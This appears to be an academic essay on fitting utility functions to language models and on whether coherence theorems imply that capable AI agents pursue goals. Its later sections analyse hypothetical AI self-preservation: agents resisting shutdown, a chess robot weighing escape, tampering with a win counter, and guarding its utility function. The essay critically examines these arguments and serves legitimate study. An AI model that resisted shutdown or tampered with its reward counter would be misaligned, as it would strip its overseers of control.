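The formula alone doesn't show that a model has preferences, because any probabilities for the next word fit it, including those for "salt" and "pepper" in a recipe. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the numbers stay the same from one question to the next. They gave twelve models choices between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, and didn't let them reason before answering.

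When one investment had both a higher return and less risk, every model favoured it in every test, once the experimenters had averaged over the two orders of presentation. For every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, at least 95 per cent of the triples they could test were consistent with a single ranking. The figure for Haiku was 86 per cent.

Other results depended on features that should not matter. When both options were the same investment, nine of the twelve models chose one label more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two. The change was largest in Google's Gemma 4, whose average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. It was smallest in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, where an even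 split would become about 54 to 46.

These figures depend partly on how strongly each model's logits respond to differences in utility. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one percentage point of extra return raises the logit by about 1.5 for Gemma but only 0.04 for Llama. If we take the average scores at face value and divide them by these amounts, the irrelevant option moved the comparison by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. The irrelevant option may therefore have changed Llama's fitted utilities more than Gemma's, even though it changed Llama's choices less.

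The same problem arises when we compare models' attitudes to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, according to a utility function of the form

u = μ − β·(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Suppose one investment offers 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and another offers 14 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. For the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, β is 0.0031, and the riskier investment comes out ahead by 2.5. For Mistral's Ministral 3, β is 0.0114, and the safer one comes out ahead by 6.9. But Ministral's logits respond less to utility, so Qwen should choose the riskier investment about 68 per cent of the time and Ministral the safer one about 66 per cent of the time. The gaps in utility are very different, while the choices are about equally decisive.

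Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the options is relatively stable but the intensity of its preferences is not. The fitted utilities can therefore predict which of two clearly different investments a model will favour, but they are less reliable when the options are close or when we need the size of the gap between them. This is also a problem for the expected utility property, because averages depend on the sizes of those gaps.

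They also trained the small Llama model to follow a chosen value of β, and its choices between investments then closely matched the target. So developers can give a model a particular attitude to risk for a task like this, but we don't yet know whether the attitude carries over to other decisions.

### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models work harder when an outcome they prefer is at stake. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted utilities in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted the preferred outcome in choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. The lowest accuracy for any model and type of outcome was 89 per cent.

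The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake, and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without being shown what the prompts had promised.

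| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result was not distinguishable from chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which leaves room for a small effect but not a large one. Bigger gaps in utility did not improve the writing, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

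The models could have these preferences and still not try harder. Under Jeffrey's formula, someone who wants a prize has a reason to try harder only if she thinks that doing so will make her more likely to get it. A model might treat the sponsor's promise as fiction, or assume that its usual effort is enough to win. In either case, it wouldn't expect extra effort to improve its chances. The result for harmful outcomes is some evidence against this explanation, because it shows that the promise can affect the writing. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a model could react to the harmful words without believing that anyone will fund anything.

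Zhou and Ackerman draw the stronger conclusion that these preferences do not act as incentives, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first claim seems right for the writing tasks they studied, but the second needs more care, because a preference could affect what a model recommends or refuses without affecting how well it writes. They mention a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models available.

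### From one task to another

To predict what a model will do in a new situation, we also need to know what it believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked language models for both probabilities and decisions in medical cases, then worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be for those decisions to be the best ones. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of disease above 20 per cent is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because at 20 per cent the expected harms of the two errors are then equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Many of the models were coherent to some degree, but they were often poor at describing the objectives their decisions implied and at adopting different ones when a user asked. Asking a model about its objectives may therefore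 not be a reliable substitute for observing its decisions.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared language models' results on standard tests of preference with their behaviour in three games, which involve a public good, a shared risk and a shared resource. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone. A model might contribute because it cares about the other player, expects a favour in return, or hasn't thought ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated each model's preferences together with other influences on its choices, such as how far ahead it plans and whether it tends to repeat its last action.

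Preferences estimated from fifteen standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. A model could express concern for the environment on a test about that alone, and still put its own payoff first when the two conflicted. Preferences fitted to play in one game predicted better, and kept some of their predictive value in the other two. All three games require the player to weigh its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment against each other, which may be why the fitted preferences carried over. Similarly, commuters' choices between cars and buses helped McFadden predict how many of them would take the train.

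## What utility theorems prove about agents, 2007 to 2026

Researchers now fit utilities to language models by asking the models questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Years earlier, others had used theorems from economics to argue that any sufficiently capable AI system would have consistent preferences, because a system without them would throw away things it wants. From this they drew a conclusion about what machines will try to do.

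### The exploitation argument

The American AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in a 2007 paper. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), he claimed that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person would drive around in circles, wasting time and energy. Competition and natural selection act only on weaknesses that someone is already exploiting, but a system that can inspect its own program could look for all its weaknesses and remove them.

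Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017). Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept one by one and that leave it with a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept such a series.
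3. So its preferences satisfy the axioms.
4. So, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a utility function represents its preferences, and it acts as if it maximised the expected value of that function.
5. So it pursues a goal, and it will try to gain resources and stop people from switching it off, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

Between 4 and 5, the subject changes from a utility function that describes an agent's preferences to a goal that the agent tries to bring about. In his talk, Omohundro first says that an agent must behave "as if" it maximises expected utility, and later that it needs an explicit utility function and has to protect it. His reason is that an agent with unclear goals might change them by accident when it rewrites itself, so an agent that loves books could end up burning them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies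 this move to an explicit function as one of his key assumptions.

Yudkowsky is more careful about the difference. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. The administrator accepts every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000. If no treatment falls in between, a price of $510,000 per life fits his decisions as well as a price of $590,000, and he may never have thought of a price.

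### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose Ann prefers milk to tea, coffee to milk, and tea to coffee, and would pay 10 cents for each improvement. She starts with a cup of tea and 3 euros. A trader gives her milk for the tea and 10 cents, then coffee for the milk and 10 cents, then tea for the coffee and 10 cents. She now has tea and 2.70 euros. After nine more rounds, she has tea and no money.

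Ann can avoid a sure loss if she looks ahead. Suppose she knows the first three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. Once she has coffee she will exchange it for tea, so accepting the coffee means ending up with tea and 2.70 euros. She would rather have milk and 2.90 euros, so she stops after the first trade, having paid 10 cents for a drink she prefers. Defenders of money-pump arguments therefore look for series of offers that cause a sure loss even to an agent who knows the offers in advance.

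Yudkowsky also describes a money pump for people who violate independence in the way Allais identified. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is set to B.

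Before the toss, B gives her an overall 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, moving the switch back to A guarantees her $1 million, so she pays another cent to do that. If she had left the switch alone, she would have saved one cent after heads and two after tails.

Yudkowsky called these cases "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and did not claim that they proved anything. A coherence theorem would show that agents who avoid self-defeating behaviour must have consistent preferences of some kind.

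### Would a capable agent avoid every sure loss?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) points out that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent will pay 1 cent to avoid any risk of a particular disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. This may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its cent, so it has not suffered a sure loss. The exploitation argument therefore can't establish all the axioms, though Hausner's version of the theory doesn't need continuity.

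Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those that came from combining Ann, Ben and Carl's rankings of drinks. Circular preferences usually do harm only if someone knows about them and can offer the right trades. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences is just as vulnerable to fraud, force and rivals with better information. A system with a detailed picture of the world would also need an impractical amount of computation to make all its preferences consistent, and its developers might do better to put the effort into teaching it about financial markets.

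A weaker claim remains plausible, that the threat of exploitation pushes capable agents towards consistency, especially in situations they meet often. Katja Grace had defended a claim of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021). It seems right, but how far the threat pushes an agent depends on how often anyone tries to exploit the agent and on the resources needed to prevent this.

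### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose a capable agent does satisfy all the axioms. In a 2018 essay the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this still doesn't make it pursue a goal, because a utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Let h be a complete history of what an agent does, and define

u(h) = 1 if h is what the agent actually does, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to those twitches. Grace thought others had probably made this objection too, and Bales traces related points to the philosophers Philip Pettit and John Broome in the early 1990s.

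The function predicts nothing, because we can write it down only after seeing what the agent does. If the robot had played the piano instead, we would have assigned 1 to playing the piano.

Even Ann's trades fit a utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. Bales does this for a similar circle of fruit trades by letting utility depend on time. If Ann trades at one, two and three o'clock, she may prefer milk to tea at one, coffee to milk at two, and tea to coffee at three. In that case, her tastes changed and she paid 30 cents to satisfy them, so the trader helped her.

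### What the utility may depend on

To rule this out, we have to restrict what Ann's utility may depend on. Here are three possibilities.

| Ann's utility may depend on | Does any function fit her three trades? |
|---|---|
| everything that happens, including the trades themselves | Yes. Give 1 to making these trades and 0 to anything else. |
| which drink she has at each time, and her money | Yes. Let her tastes change every hour. |
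| only her final drink and money, with more money always better | No. |

To see why nothing fits in the last case, treat each trade as a choice between two final outcomes. Her choices require

u(tea, €2.70) ≥ u(coffee, €2.80) ≥ u(milk, €2.90) ≥ u(tea, €3.00).

So tea and 2.70 euros would have to be at least as good as tea and 3 euros, but we have assumed that more money is better.

Because this restriction excludes some behaviour, it also lets us make predictions. Suppose Ben starts with tea and 3 euros too. He pays 10 cents to change the tea for milk and another 10 cents to change the milk for coffee, then refuses to pay for tea. If his utility depends only on his final drink and money, then

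u(coffee, €2.80) ≥ u(milk, €2.90) ≥ u(tea, €3.00).

Suppose someone trades tea and 20 cents for coffee in two steps. If his utility depends only on what he ends up with, he should be willing to make the same trade in one step tomorrow. If his utility may depend on everything that happens, we can't predict this, because buying coffee in one step is a different history from buying it in two, and we can't infer its utility from his earlier choices.

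The argument depends partly on the assumption about money. If Ann wants to get rid of her change, tea and 2.70 euros may be better for her than tea and 3 euros, and she has lost nothing by her own standards. Yudkowsky gives the example of a trader who starts with 8 apples and an orange and has 5 apples and an orange after three exchanges. The trader has wasted three apples if she wants apples, but not if she enjoys making exchanges. We can't say that an agent has exploitable preferences until we have said what it cares about, and we can't learn that from the theorems.

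A restriction can also be false of the agent. Someone who keeps a promise to her own disadvantage cares about how an outcome came about, and so does the mother in Machina's example, who wants to toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat. Such people are not irrational, but a model in which utility depends only on who gets what in the end will misdescribe them.

We therefore need evidence that a restriction holds for the agent we want to predict. For future AI systems, Bales suggests looking at how developers train current ones, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. His example is an agent whose utility is the number of chess games it wins, wherever and whenever it wins them. Such an agent plausibly has reason to gather resources and stay switched on. But this prediction comes from the assumption that the agent wants to win as many games as possible,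 not from the theorem that some utility function represents it. We also need to restrict the agent's beliefs, because an agent that believes twitching is the way to win at chess will twitch rather than gather resources.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the exploitation argument for a different reason. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he checked the results that writers on AI had cited and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker identify which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they don't concern losses. The Dutch book theorems show that someone can offer bets that guarantee a loss to an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't constrain what the agent should want.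 The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought was the real argument for expected utility, also concerns losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose Ann has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. Those two utilities must differ, since she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

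Suppose Ann has the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the two together to the album, so she may trade them for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she may then trade the album for the egg. After both trades she has lost a dollar, which can happen even if she knew about both offers from the start.

But Ann's preferences don't force her to make both exchanges. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the egg with the dollar, she won't accept the egg without it, so she keeps the album and has no reason to regret this.

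The policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then she would also prefer X to Z. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, so she would not have turned X down.

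A commenter on the essay offered as a counterexample a small theorem about an agent that names a price for every exchange. Suppose Ann would pay 10 cents to swap tea for milk and 10 cents to swap milk for coffee. If no cycle of trades can lose her money, she must demand at least 20 cents to swap the coffee back for tea, so her preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it shows only that her preferences aren't circular. It also assumes completeness, since someone who can name a price for every exchange has no gaps in her preferences.

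The commenter then agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition, but thought the definition odd because people often leave out some of a theorem's assumptions when they describe it in ordinary language. The commenter also said that critics had already made the main point in different words, by observing that the arguments don't show an agent must have preferences at all. Another comment on *There are no coherence theorems* asked for a stronger case against completeness itself.

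Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model an agent's behaviour, though he doesn't defend this at length. Ann's case gives him some support. Once she has chosen the album over the egg and dollar, she will refuse the egg alone, just as she would if she ranked the album above it. A utility function with the album at the top fits all her choices from the first offer on. Her policy makes her act as if her preferences were complete, though they still aren't. But if she had started with the album, she might have exchanged it for the egg, so a function that fits one series of offers may not fit another.

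Thornley seems to be right that the threat of loss does not force an agent to have complete preferences. Utilities can still describe an agent whose preferences are incomplete, as long as the description uses more than one function, as Mandler's did. Suppose both of Ann's functions give 10 to the egg and 11 to the egg with a dollar, but one gives 8 to the album and the other gives it 13. She prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher, so she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone but has no preference between the album and either of them.

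### How much does a utility function help us predict?

Shah's twitching robot shows that having a utility function is no evidence of having a goal. Ronny Fernandez accepts this in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply on LessWrong, but argues that a system's behaviour is goal-directed when it is useful to model the system as a maximiser. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

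MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They begin by choosing what the utility may depend on. For each average utility the agent could achieve, they then find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision, this behaviour follows the logit formula, with the expected utility of each option multiplied by a number β. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the best option. MacDermott and colleagues pick the β that predicts the agent best. The score is

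average of ln P(the option it chose) − ln(1/n),

where P is the probability that the formula gives and n is the number of options. The last term is what we would get by guessing at random, so the score measures how much the utility function improves on a guess.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β predicts exactly this, so the average logarithm is

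0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

We can use the same method when the utility depends on something else. In the last column of this table, the mouse cares only about which way it runs, whether or not there is cheese there.

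| Mouse | Utility depends on getting cheese | Utility depends on running left or right |
|---|---|---|
| always runs to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| runs to the cheese 80% of the time, on either side | 0.19 | 0 |
| always runs left | 0 | 0.69 |
| runs at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always runs left gets cheese half the time, as it would by chance, so a desire for cheese doesn't help us predict its behavior. A desire to run left predicts its behavior perfectly, but only in the way that a desire to twitch predicts the behavior of Shah's robot. If we let utility depend on both the position of the cheese and the direction of running, every mouse that behaves predictably gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative.

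The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, because doubling them halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always finds the cheese seem more goal-directed. With three or more options, however, an increasing transformation can change the score, because the logit formula uses the sizes of the gaps between utilities. The measure therefore needs cardinal utility. Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

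One can read the score as an amount of evidence. Over ten separate runs, the 80 per cent mouse's score adds up to 1.9, so its behaviour is typically about 7 times as probable under the best-fitting desire for cheese as under random running. For a mouse that finds the cheese in all ten runs, the factor is 1,024.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. In another test, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and let the agent act optimally. Its score for the true goal fell because a larger area is easier to reach by accident. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest part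 of the goal and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

That result shows that the function that best predicts an agent in one environment may not be the one it would follow in another, just as the two reward functions in the roadworks example agreed until the road closed. A low score also doesn't prove that the agent has no goal, since it may have one that nobody thought to measure. Zhou and Ackerman found a similar problem with language models. The utilities they fitted predicted the models' choices between outcomes but not how well the models wrote.

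### What a chess robot needs

Omohundro said that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off. Different predictions about such a robot require different kinds of utility, ordinal or cardinal.

If the agent wants to play as many games as possible, a ranking of outcomes is enough, without cardinal utility, to predict that it would rather play 100 more games than 10, and that it will stay on if it gives up nothing by doing so. A complete and transitive ranking of final outcomes is also enough to protect it from a trader like Ann's.

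Whether the robot will take a risk to stay on depends on how it chooses between gambles and on the probability it assigns to escaping. If it cooperates, it plays 10 more games and we switch it off. If it resists, it has a 20 per cent chance of escaping and playing 100 games, but otherwise we switch it off at once. If its VNM utility is the number of games, resisting is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and cooperating is worth 10, so it resists. If its VNM utility is the square root of the number of games, resisting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and cooperating about 3.2, so it cooperates. The robot ranks more games above fewer in both cases, so that ranking alone doesn't predict whether it will resist.

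Other predictions depend on what is inside the robot. Omohundro imagines that it has a counter for the games it has won. One robot may act to win games and another to maximize the counter. As long as winning is the only way to raise the counter, they behave alike, and the same utilities fit both. When they learn how to change the counter directly, the first goes on playing and the second stops. We can't tell them apart using a utility function fitted to their past games. We would have to test them with a counter they can change, or find out how their programs choose moves.

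The claim that the robot will protect its utility function is also about its internal workings. If the function is only our summary of its choices, the robot contains no function to protect. It might still guard whatever makes it play chess, but only if it can foresee that a change to its program would lead to fewer games, and cares about games that a later version of itself will play. A capable robot may well meet both conditions, but the theorems don't show that it does, since they apply equally to a robot that has never represented its own future.
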